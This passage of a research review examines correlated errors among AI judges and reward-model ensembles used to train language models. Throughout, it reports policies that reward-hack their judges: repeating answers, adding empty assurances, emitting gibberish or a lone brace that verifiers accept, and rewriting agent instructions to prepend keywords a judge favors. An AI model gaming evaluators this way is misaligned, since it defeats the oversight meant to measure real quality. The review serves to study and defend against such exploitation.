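This method can't detect errors that most people make, because it counts the majority label as correct. Suppose that, in a task with two possible answers, 90% of people are wrong on a misleading fifth of the items and 10% are wrong on the rest. If their answers are scored against the truth, their errors have a correlation of 0.53, and ten people are worth 1.7 independent votes. If their answers are scored against their own majority, 10% of people seem to be wrong on each item, so the correlation is zero and ten people seem to be worth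 ten independent votes. An AI judge that answered the misleading items correctly would be marked wrong on them.

How many human labels a panel of AI judges is worth also depends on what the comparison measures. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested 32 judges on the same three datasets and found only 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes. The panel matched the full distribution of human opinion as closely as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly drawn human labels would. It was worth 4.2 to 6.5 human labels when the comparison instead measured how varied the deviations from that distribution were.

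A study of forecasting suggests a larger difference between people and AI models. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probabilities of 568 events from the forecasting site Metaculus. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which made the three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro cites a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 for people.

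The two figures are not directly comparable, because the human range comes from a 2014 publication rather than from these questions. Spiro also defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome (0 or 1), so an unpredictable outcome gives every forecaster a similar error. Two forecasters who knew the exact probability of each event would have perfectly correlated errors. The Metaculus crowd had a mean squared error of 0.084, about half the models' average of 0.175. If the models' forecasts had scattered independently around the crowd's, the crowd's error alone would have given them a correlation of about 0.5. The rest of the 0.77 correlation is better evidence that the models share mistakes.

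People who work in the same way can also share many errors. The programming evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study worked in the same way, and their verdicts had a correlation of about 0.51 even after accounting for whether the programs were correct, which is as high as in many AI panels.

### Do better models make the same mistakes?

Simple agreement is a poor measure of shared error because two accurate models agree whenever both are right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong.

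| Source of the answers | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

On the Hugging Face data, a shared developer raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points and a shared architecture by 7.6. More accurate models also agreed more, even after accounting for these factors. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed 13.5 points more often when both were wrong, while a shared developer added 2.2 points.

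Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that corrects for accuracy across all questions:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here c_obs is the chance that answers drawn from the two models' output probabilities match, and c_exp is the same chance for independent models with the same accuracies as those two. For example, two independent models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would both be right on 64% of them and pick the same wrong option on 1.3%, so they would match on 65.3%. If two models with that accuracy match on 80%, κ_p is (0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653) = 0.42.

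Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those of other developers in its group. On both benchmarks, models in the more accurate groups were more similar to each other. They also found that judges without an answer key favor models that resemble them. A Qwen judge with 72 billion parameters judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was ten points more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions. Across nine judges, the correlation between score and similarity was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. Kim and colleagues explain that this can happen because a judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have given the same one.

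More recent judges continue the trend. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared several panels on the same 400 pairs from RewardBench.

| Panel | Average accuracy of a judge | Error correlation | Effective votes | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models, two prompts each | 63% | 0.18 | 3.75 | 60.3% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.64 | 88.2% |
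| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier and five open models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The panel with the fewest effective votes had the most accurate majority, so the number of effective votes is not enough on its own for choosing a panel. Diversity helped more on a dataset of safety preferences, where the GPT, Claude and Grok judges averaged only 71% accuracy. Their majority was right 68.0% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the mixed panel.

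Mistakes in the reference labels may explain part of the trend. If 3% of the labels are wrong, accurate judges will all disagree with those labels and seem to share an error. Even if the judges' real errors were independent, their measured errors would then have a correlation of 0.32 for judges that match 92% of the labels, and 0.01 for judges that match only 63%. Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of the labels at random and found little effect on the correlation among the small open models, which is consistent with this calculation. Their test does not rule out a larger effect among accurate judges.

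### Where shared errors come from

Judges that have nothing else in common can still err on the same items because those items are difficult. So far, measures of difficulty have explained little of the correlation between judges' errors. In Kohli's study, differences in how much people disagreed about an item accounted for 6.8% of the shortfall on MNLI, or 13.5% with finer categories. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how difficult each item was for the small open models, and the correlation among frontier judges on RewardBench hardly changed. Neither adjustment would capture items that are difficult mainly for strong models.

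Language models can err in the same direction on the same items, which difficulty alone doesn't explain. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 models estimate unfamiliar quantities. Repeated answers from one model scattered independently around that model's average for the item, so averaging them removed the scatter but left the model's average error. Much of this remaining error was common to other models. The models' average errors had a correlation of about 0.65 with one another, even after the analysis limited the influence of extreme items.

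A shared base model is another source of correlated errors. *SynthAVE* found an error correlation of 0.53 between judges of the same family and 0.34 between judges of different families. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Llama favored words about personal agency, while those built on Gemma favored words about connection with others. Training on more preference data reduced the difference, but some models still showed it after more than 630,000 preferences. Reward models with the same base can therefore share errors even when trained on separate labels.

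Using different base models doesn't guarantee independent errors. In Kohli's panel, the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different developers, with Claude and Gemini the highest at 0.60. Hossain and colleagues found about the same correlation between frontier judges from different companies (0.42) as between Gemini models (0.40).

Overlapping training data could explain why models from different companies make similar errors, but direct evidence is scarce. Spiro found that the models overestimated probabilities most in the same subject areas as human forecasters had before ChatGPT's release, which suggests that the models learned human biases from text. But the correlation of 0.87 is based on only five subject areas, and it disappeared in the smaller set of later questions.

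Models trained on the same human preferences should also learn the same biases, as the experiments with skewed formatting preferences suggest. It is less clear how much this contributes to the correlations among judges. When Hossain and colleagues trained three open models on about 200 preference pairs, the models' error correlation fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153. Such brief training is weak evidence of what a developer's full post-training does. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different type of judge, and could not separate shared training from other causes, such as reading the rubric too literally.

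### Finding errors that agreement hides

When two judges make the same mistake, comparing their verdicts reveals nothing. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call this false agreement. If the judges accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, the share of false claims that both accept is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

A modest improvement in two judges' accuracy can reduce their shared errors more than a modest reduction in the correlation between their errors (ρ). Suppose each judge accepts 20% of false claims and ρ is 0.36. Both judges then accept 9.8% of false claims, compared with 4% if their errors were independent. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces the 9.8% to 8.2%, while keeping ρ at 0.36 and lowering each judge's error rate to 15% reduces it to 6.8%.

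Gorbett and colleagues used simple classifiers, called probes, to read the verdicts of 15 open models from their internal activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

Some shared errors can also be proved without labels. Each judge sees a claim and its opposite separately, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both judges accept both claims, they must share an error, because the claims can't both be true. The method can't detect a shared error when both judges accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those verdicts are consistent. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of what two models jointly accepted was false, but the method could prove only 2% to 11%.

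A detector trained on labeled activations from both models separated shared errors from true claims with an AUC of 0.82, which fell to 0.64–0.66 on datasets outside its training data. Activations from one model worked as well as those from both, and probes trained only to recognize true claims did better, with an AUC of 0.90, so the detector was not picking up a signal specific to shared errors.

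### Errors shared by people and AI judges

The clearest direct comparison is *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026), in which 136 people and four AI models tried to distinguish real photographs, such as pictures of damaged goods, from AI-generated versions. Correctness on individual images had a correlation of 0.66 to 0.84 between models, but only 0.26 to 0.34 between models and people. The models shared a strong bias toward calling images real. They never called a real photograph fake, but they missed most of the fakes from the better image generators.

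*Humanity's First Exam* (2026) also found that people and models find different questions difficult. Across 19 kinds of question, their accuracies had a rank correlation of −0.64. People did best on visual questions, where models did worst. However, the researchers built the test from questions that at least one model had answered incorrectly, which may exaggerate the contrast.

In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), people and two AI judges graded answers to riddles. When the AI judges disagreed about an answer, the people disagreed 27% of the time, 8.4 times as often as when the AI judges agreed. This suggests that people and AI judges find some of the same answers hard to grade, though they may not make the same mistakes. Measured against the human grades, the two AI judges shared about two-thirds of their errors.

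There is less evidence on preference judgments. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested reward models and AI judges for biases toward features such as length, jargon and vagueness. The models' preferences conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of comparisons, so they do not simply reproduce human taste. But this test treats the majority as correct, so it cannot reveal a bias that people and AI judges share. Tan and colleagues could detect shared mistakes because they knew which photographs were real. For essays or advice, researchers could create a known correct answer by adding a flaw to one of two identical responses.

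## Does averaging several judges stop a policy from exploiting them?

Averaging reduces the effect of a flaw that only some judges have, but not of one they all share. Stricter rules, such as using the lowest score, protect better against one faulty judge but also fail when every judge is wrong. In experiments, using several judges usually reduces or delays exploitation but does not end it. In one test, giving the judge a few correct answers worked better than adding more judges.

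### Ways to combine scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules. If k judges give a response the scores r₁ to r_k, with mean r̄ and variance v, the combined reward is one of

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \bar r, \qquad R_{\text{min}} = \min_i r_i, \qquad R_{\text{penalty}} = \bar r - \lambda v$$

The variance v measures how much the judges disagree, and λ sets how heavily disagreement counts against a response. The table applies the rules to invented scores from three judges, with λ = 0.5.

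| Response | True score | Judges' scores | Variance | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, no errors | 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Poor, one judge adds 3 | 3 | 6, 3, 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Poor, one judge adds 9 | 3 | 12, 3, 3 | 18 | 6 | 3 | −3 |
| Poor, all judges add 3 | 3 | 6, 6, 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Good, one judge subtracts 3 | 5 | 5, 5, 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

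Taking the mean divides one judge's error by three. That keeps the poor response below the good one if the error is 3 points, but not if it is 9. Taking the minimum removes the effect of inflated scores as long as at least one judge is not fooled, but one harsh judge can then pull a good response below a poor one, as in the last row. When all three judges add 3 points to the poor response, every rule gives it a 6 and the variance of their scores is zero.

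Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the three rules are versions of one formula:

$$R_\beta = -\beta \ln\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_i e^{-r_i/\beta}\right]$$

The formula gives extra weight to harsher judges, especially when β is small. Suppose eight of ten judges give a response 5 points and two give it 1. The combined score is close to the mean of 4.2 for a very large β, 2.5 for β = 1, and 1.2 for β = 0.1, which is close to the minimum. If the scores follow a bell curve, the formula becomes the mean minus v/(2β), which is the penalty rule. With these ten judges and β = 0.1, the penalty rule would give −8.6, far below any judge's score. The penalty is also imprecise for small panels, since an estimate of the variance from five judges has a typical error of 71%. If all judges give the same score, the formula returns that score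 for every β, even if it is wrong.

Taking the minimum also requires the models' scores to be on a common scale. The Bradley–Terry formula allows any constant to be added to a reward model's scores for a prompt. If one model scores every response to a prompt ten points lower than the others, the minimum always comes from that model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, prevent this with a small extra term in training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair toward zero. The mean does not need this correction, because a constant offset shifts the mean equally for every response to a prompt.

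Finally, the judges must measure the same quality, because rewards for different qualities can each be free of error and still add up to a bad reward. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo et al., 2026) studies such sums, for example one point for a correct answer plus one for a short response. If a serious attempt is long and succeeds 60% of the time, it earns 0.6 points on average, while a short wrong guess always earns 1. Qwen3-4B trained on such a sum solved 22.0% of problems within four attempts, compared with 58.1% when only correct answers could earn the brevity reward.

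### How far dilution protects a policy

If only one of k judges gives a style an undeserved bonus δ, averaging reduces the bonus to δ/k. With a KL penalty of weight β, optimization then multiplies the style's odds by exp(δ/(kβ)) instead of exp(δ/β). The table uses the earlier example of a style that starts at 1% of responses and earns a bonus of 0.5, with β = 0.05.

| Number of judges | Final share if one judge has the flaw | Final share if all have it |
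|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 3 | 22% | 99.6% |
| 5 | 6.9% | 99.6% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 99.6% |

When only one of ten judges has a flaw, averaging their scores limits exploitation of that flaw as much as a KL penalty ten times as strong would, without holding back improvements that all the judges reward. But without any KL penalty, even a tenth of the bonus would eventually make the style spread, unless styled responses were worse in some way that lowered the judges' scores.

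Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove a general version in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*. They consider n reward models drawn independently from some source, such as repeated training runs, and write r̄ for the average reward over infinitely many draws. They first show that if two rewards differ little on the starting policy's responses, the policies that are optimal for them under the same KL penalty earn similar true reward. They then show that the average of n models typically differs from r̄ by an amount proportional to 1/√n. The true reward of a policy trained on the average of n models therefore approaches that of a policy trained on r̄, at a rate of 1/√n.

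If r̄ equals the true reward, a large enough panel leads to the best possible policy. If the source is biased, r̄ has the same bias, and a larger panel only brings the policy closer to the one that maximizes the biased reward.

The rate is little help in estimating how many judges a developer needs, because the bound includes a constant that can be as large as exp(2M/β)/β, where M is the largest possible size of a reward. For M = 1 and β = 0.1, that is almost five billion. That value is a worst case, and the paper's experiments did not include ensembles.

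### The first reward-model ensembles

Coste and colleagues tested the three rules in the gold-reward setup of Gao, Schulman and Hilton. A reward model with 7 billion parameters labeled pairs of responses. The researchers made one change to the setup, reversing 25% of the labels in some runs to make it more realistic. They trained five small reward models on the same labels, varying only the random seed, which set the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the data.

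In best-of-n selection from up to 12,500 responses, ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models raised the final gold reward above that of single models by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy labels. With noisy labels, averaging the ensemble's scores still led to overoptimization, while taking the minimum score or penalizing disagreement did not. Under PPO, those two methods reduced overoptimization but needed a KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent it entirely. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which also limited real improvement.

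All five models were trained on the same reversed labels, so the panel could remove only errors that varied with the seed. Many of the errors that selection exploited apparently did vary. But the mistakes in the labels were all random, so the experiment did not test a bias shared by human raters.

Eisenstein and colleagues used real preference data, and their results were less favorable. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, with different seeds and different samples of the same text, then fine-tuned each one five times to produce 25 reward models per size. This let them compare ensembles whose members differed from pretraining onward with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Reward models of the same size were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but when two with different pretraining scored the same 16 responses, they gave the highest score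 to different responses more than half the time.

The table shows how often the selected summary of a Reddit post beat one from the starting policy, according to a larger reward model.

| Reward used for selection | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model (average) | 85.3% |
| Mean of five that differ only in fine-tuning | 87.3% |
| Mean of five that differ in pretraining | 90.0% |

The rule for combining the judges' scores mattered less than which judges were included. Taking the mean usually gave the best or nearly the best results, while taking the minimum did worse overall.

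Reinforcement learning still exploited flaws that all the ensemble members shared. In the assistant preference data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists, but lists made up about half of the answers from the policy trained on the ensemble. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, although raters had preferred only slightly longer ones. When the reward measured factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and omitted numbers, which left fewer facts to get wrong.

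Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles tend to disagree about close cases but can all extrapolate in the same way far from their training data. Suppose five models value each unit of some feature at 0.10 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the disagreement penalty is λ = 0.5 times the variance of their scores. Then 50 units add 5 points to the average score and only 0.125 to the penalty. Adding more units keeps raising the penalized reward until the feature reaches 1,000 units.

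An evaluator can also miss exploitation when it shares training data with the judges. A larger reward model trained on the same preferences detected less exploitation than PaLM 2, a language model that was not trained on them.

### What disagreement cannot detect

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* separates the error that makes judges disagree from the error that survives in their mean. If J judges have errors with variance σ² and correlation ρ, and no judge is generally harsher than the others, then

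$$\mathbb{E}[\text{disagreement}] = \sigma^2(1-\rho)\,\frac{J-1}{J}$$

Adding the error variance of the mean, σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/J), gives exactly σ². For judges of a given accuracy, less disagreement therefore means a larger error in the mean. These are the values for four judges with σ² = 1:

| Error correlation | Expected disagreement | Error variance of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
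| 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.85 |

A developer who sees little disagreement among the judges can't tell whether they are accurate or make the same mistakes. For example, the strict judge in Yue and Vance's experiments doubted answers that named the capitals of former states. A panel whose members all shared that doubt would reject such answers unanimously.

Detecting an error that the judges share requires an outside measure of quality, but random error in that measure, such as mistakes in reference labels, looks exactly like a shared error. The paper's remedy is to use two outside measures with independent errors. For each response, the judges' apparent error under one measure is multiplied by their apparent error under the other. Averaging these products over many responses cancels the measures' own errors. However, independent measures are hard to find. Two reward models from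 different families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on math solutions but −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

The paper also bounds how much error can raise the top score among K responses. The bound grows with √(V ln K), where V is the error variance of the mean. Halving V lets a developer square K, for example from 32 to 1,024, without raising the bound. If the judges' errors have a correlation above 0.5, averaging can't halve V, however many judges are on the panel.

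One test compared ways of using scores from five judges to pick one of 32 solutions to each grade-school math problem. Picking by the mean score gave a correct solution for 10.0% of the problems, compared with 10.8% for both the minimum score and the disagreement penalty, and 7.5% for the best single judge. Any of these differences from the mean could be due to chance. On average, five judges beat one by 2.8 percentage points. The model that wrote the solutions was very weak, with 3% of them correct, and the test covered selection, not training.

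### Dropping the responses that judges dispute

A developer can also skip responses on which judges disagree. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Judging the Judges* with a method called RaRE. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO to answer medical questions, while language models graded the responses against rubrics. If two judges' ratings of a response differed by more than 30% of the scale, RaRE replaced its reward with the average reward of the undisputed responses in its group. This gave the disputed response an advantage of zero, so it did not affect the policy.

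Some runs also used the probabilities that each judge assigned to the ratings from 1 to 5, giving less weight to judges that spread their probability over several ratings. The table gives scores on HealthBench, a benchmark of health questions. The untrained model scored 0.257 on it.

| Judges in training | How the scores were combined | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | – | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | – | 0.338 |
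| GPT-4o mini | – | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | Mean | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | Mean, disputed responses dropped | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini | Mean, disputed responses dropped | 0.295 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini | Weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini | Weighted by confidence, disputed responses dropped | 0.364 |

A plain average of Gemini's and DeepSeek's scores did worse than DeepSeek alone. Dropping about 5% of the responses made the pair slightly better than either judge alone. But with DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, dropping disputed responses without confidence weights produced a worse model than either judge did alone.

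The results also depended erratically on the threshold. On 1,000 of the test questions, the Gemini and DeepSeek pair scored 0.314 with nothing dropped, 0.330 with a 30% threshold, and 0.273 with a 35% threshold, which dropped only 2% of responses. Removing so few responses seems unlikely to do harm, so chance differences between training runs may explain part of the pattern. Liu and colleagues chose the 30% threshold using these questions, which were also part of the final test, so the optimizer's curse may have inflated the score of 0.347. For science questions, they chose the threshold on separate questions and trained five models per setting. RaRE scored 0.412 there and the best single judge scored 0.406, but the difference was not statistically significant.

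Dropping disputed responses can't remove a bias toward length that the judges share. In a comparison of four of the judges, training with each one alone made responses about two to three times as long. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that shared biases remain, and warn that the filter can discard a response when one judge has correctly detected a danger that the other missed.

### A crowd of evaluators that still failed

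Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a policy against a panel for long enough to see whether it would fail. Qwen3-4B-Base solved grade-school math problems, and an evaluator without the answer key was asked whether each answer was correct. The reward was the log probability the evaluator gave to "Yes". When the policy served as its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly as high as with training on the correct answers.

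When training continued, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed. The policy repeated its final answer or added empty assurances, such as calling its answer "the only logical conclusion". The researchers then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the policy itself and fixed versions of Llama, SmolLM3 and Mistral NeMo. This made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training because the policy found phrasing that most of the evaluators accepted.

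Averaging logarithms is already a cautious rule. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 99% and the fourth gives it 1%, the reward is the same as if all four had given 31%, whereas the ordinary average is 75%. The policy therefore had a strong incentive to find wrong answers that no evaluator firmly rejected.

Showing a single evaluator the correct answer on 1% of the training problems largely prevented the collapse. The logarithm in the reward may explain why so few were enough. Suppose an honest solution gets a "Yes" probability of 95% and a persuasive wrong one gets 99%. The wrong solution's reward is then higher by ln(0.99/0.95) = 0.04 per problem. But if the evaluator sees the correct answer and lowers the wrong solution's probability to 0.1%, its reward is lower than the honest solution's by about 6.9. Averaged over all problems, that loss is about 0.07, which outweighs the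 gain.

### When the policy grades itself

When a policy supplies its own reward, the judge makes the same mistakes as the policy. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* studies such methods, including self-consistency, which treats the policy's most common answer to a problem as correct. Suppose the right answer is 24, and the policy answers 18 in ten of 16 responses, 24 in four and something else in two. The ten responses of 18 receive a reward of 1 and an advantage of 0.77, while the four right ones receive 0 and an advantage of −1.29, so 14 of the 16 rewards are wrong. The next update makes the policy more likely to answer 18.

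Self-grading against the most common answer makes no errors when that answer is right. It reinforces the answer the policy already gives most often, so its value depends on how often the policy is right. In controlled tests that held the total amount of error constant, rewarding wrong responses did more harm than failing to reward right ones.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on competition problems without the answer key, and the results were compared with training on correct answers. The table shows average accuracy on six benchmarks and the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts.

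| Source of the reward | Accuracy | Solved within eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| Language model judging each response | 13.4% | 22.5% |
| Policy's most common answer | 33.0% | 47.1% |
| Best earlier self-rewarding method | 35.3% | 51.2% |
| Two policies combined | 37.5% | 52.8% |
| Correct answers | 38.9% | 55.5% |

The combined method trained two copies of the policy on different problems and pooled their answers. When the copies were unsure, it gave partial credit to less common answers and used fewer responses with the leading answer for updates. It merged the copies into one model after training.

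This ensemble recovered most of the benefit of correct answers, although its members started from the same model, possibly because it compared final answers instead of judging whether a solution looked right. Persuasive phrasing then earns nothing, and wrong solutions are less likely to agree than correct ones because different mistakes often lead to different numbers. But if both copies confidently make the same mistake, the wrong answer still earns nearly the full reward. The ensemble also solved slightly fewer problems within eight attempts than the untrained model, so part of its gain came from more consistently giving answers it could already find.

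## Can a noisy judge be a better training reward than a precise but skewed one?

A noisy judge can be the better training reward if training lasts long enough for the policy to exploit the skewed judge's flaw. In a short run, or if the policy never finds the flaw, the precise but skewed judge trains a better policy. Experiments with planted errors support this. The evidence from real judges mainly shows that a judge's accuracy is a poor guide to how it will perform in training.

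### The argument

The argument has three premises:

1. Random errors shrink the average update without changing its direction, as long as J is positive.
2. A policy can learn to trigger a systematic false positive, and training then rewards the trigger as much as a right answer.
3. Accuracy on a fixed set of responses counts a judge's errors but does not show which of them a policy could learn to trigger.

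A less accurate judge can therefore train a better policy. In the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, Qwen lost only a few points of accuracy when the verifier accepted half of all wrong answers at random, but it lost almost all of its ability when every response containing "python" earned the reward.

The conclusion is only that this can happen. How likely it is depends on how often the policy produces the trigger, how long training lasts and how many problems the policy can learn to solve.

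### Two judges over 3,000 updates

In a hypothetical example, a policy can learn to solve 80% of its problems and starts out solving half of those, while the other 20% are too hard for it. On any problem, 2% of its responses skip the work and say "the answer follows directly", and these responses are always wrong. The noisy judge gives the wrong verdict on a random 30% of responses, so its accuracy is 70% and J = 0.4. The skewed judge errs only by accepting every response that contains the phrase, so its accuracy on the starting policy is 98%.

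As in the earlier idealized update, the log-odds of any feature change by the learning rate α times its reward gap. Let h be the share of responses with the phrase and a the share of honest attempts that are right. Under the skewed judge, the phrase earns 1 and an honest attempt earns a on average, so

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{h}{1-h} = \alpha\,(1-a)$$

Because a cannot exceed 0.8, the phrase never stops spreading. Under the noisy judge, the phrase earns 0.3 and an honest attempt 0.3 + 0.4a, so the phrase becomes rarer. But right answers also gain on wrong ones at only 0.4 times the speed. With α = 0.01, the two runs develop as follows:

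| Updates | Right answers, noisy judge | Right answers, skewed judge | Accuracy of the skewed judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39% | 39% | 98% |
| 200 | 54% | 67% | 95% |
| 500 | 70% | 72% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 78% | 63% | 79% |
| 2,000 | 80% | 27% | 34% |
| 3,000 | 80% | 5% | 7% |

The policy trained with the skewed judge peaks at 73% after about 420 updates and falls behind the policy trained with the noisy judge after about 560. The skewed judge has not changed, but by update 2,000 two-thirds of the responses contain the phrase it misjudges, and the average reward has risen from 0.41 to 0.93. The noisy judge's accuracy stays at 70% throughout.

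The phrase takes over because it is the only thing that earns a reward on the hard problems. If the policy could learn to solve every problem, the phrase would level off at about 4% of responses. The skewed judge would then train the policy to 96% accuracy, and the noisy judge would need about 800 updates to match that.

### When the skewed judge still wins

A developer who stops before update 560 gets a better policy from the skewed judge. A KL penalty can have the same effect as stopping early. In this model, a run with penalty weight β ends at the policy an unpenalized run reaches after 1/(αβ) updates. With β = 0.2, that is 500 updates, and the skewed judge produces a slightly better policy than the noisy one. With β = 0.1, it is 1,000 updates, and the skewed judge's policy is much worse.

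The skewed judge also remains the better reward for much longer if the policy rarely writes the trigger phrase at the start. If the phrase initially appeared in one response in a million, it would take about 6,600 updates to appear in half of all responses, instead of 1,700. If the policy never wrote it, the flaw would do no harm. A phrase that accompanies a real attempt at the task, like "Certainly" in the arithmetic experiments, would stop further progress but would not undo what the policy had already learned.

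Having only a limited number of verdicts also favors the skewed judge. The table shows average updates and omits the random variation around them. When the noisy judge flips 30% of its verdicts, that variation raises the number of responses needed about sixfold.

Finally, the noisy judge must make new random errors each time it scores an output. If developers fit a reward model to its verdicts, the errors become fixed in that model, and the policy may be able to exploit them too.

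### A more accurate verifier that failed in training

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *From Accuracy to Robustness* that improving a verifier's accuracy can make it a worse reward. They began with rule-based math checkers, which almost never accepted a wrong answer but rejected 14% of right ones on average. To recover those, they had a small language model recheck every answer the rules rejected. They tried this model both before and after fine-tuning it to verify answers.

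The table gives each model's precision (the share of accepted answers that are right) and recall (the share of right answers it accepts), measured only on answers the rules had rejected. The last column gives Qwen2.5-7B's best average score on six math benchmarks during training.

| Model that rechecks rejected answers | Precision | Recall | Best score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 55.0 |
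| Original model | 0.68 | 0.49 | 57.3 |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.73 | 0.62 | 55.6 |

After about 450 steps with the fine-tuned verifier, the training reward rose sharply, but the reward from GPT-4o, the oracle, showed no such rise. The policy had learned to produce a lone "{" or long strings of gibberish, which the verifier accepted, and the policy's accuracy then collapsed. Fine-tuning had raised the verifier's acceptance rate for wrong answers with misleading opening phrases from 21.7% to 35.0%.

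This supports the third premise but does not show that random errors are better, because the original model's errors had patterns too. It accepted empty symbols 23.6% of the time. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to exploit those patterns. Lyu and colleagues compared the same two judges on hard problems and got a similar result.

A verifier can also be both accurate and robust. xVerify-3B, which gives a verdict without writing out its reasoning, had a precision of 0.90 and accepted at most 1.1% of the wrong answers in the main categories of attack. When it supplied the training reward, the reward stayed within 0.004 of the oracle's throughout training. General-Verifier had the same precision and a higher recall, so a developer comparing accuracy alone would have preferred it, but it accepted up to 28.5% of the wrong answers in those categories.

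A judge's measured accuracy can overstate its true accuracy if developers tune the judge on the test examples. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the 15 code directories used to tune it, but only 51.9% on the full set of 54 repositories. An automatic optimizer also raised the scores this judge gave without improving the work. It changed an agent's instructions so that every explanation began with a block of keywords the judge favored.

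### Accurate reward models that train slowly

In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) reported that moderately accurate reward models produced better policies than the most accurate ones. They trained T5 language models to answer factual questions, using reward models whose accuracy ranged from 44% to 77%. They suggested that very accurate reward models cause overfitting.

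The evidence for this paradox is weak. The reward models that evaluated the final policies were only 70% to 78% accurate, hardly better than the best ones used in training. Each task also had many moderately accurate reward models but only one that was the most accurate, so a moderately accurate one could easily rank first by chance.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers a better-supported explanation. A reward model's accuracy depends only on how it ranks responses, but the size of an update depends on how far apart it scores them. Suppose a policy writes two responses equally often. One reward model scores them 0.49 and 0.51, and another scores them 0 and 1. Both rank the responses correctly, but the first gives an update a fiftieth as large.

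They measure this separation by the reward variance, which is the variance of a reward model's scores over the policy's responses to a prompt. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as

$$\left(\text{average reward variance}\right)^{-1/3}$$

If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is therefore ten times longer, however accurate the reward model is.

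In one experiment, the language model Pythia-2.8B was trained with a reward model that ranked every pair correctly but gave similar scores to most responses. The true reward rose much more slowly than with reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own response pairs correctly. After one pass through the data, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own response pairs. A measure that combined variance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94. These figures cover only a handful of reward models.

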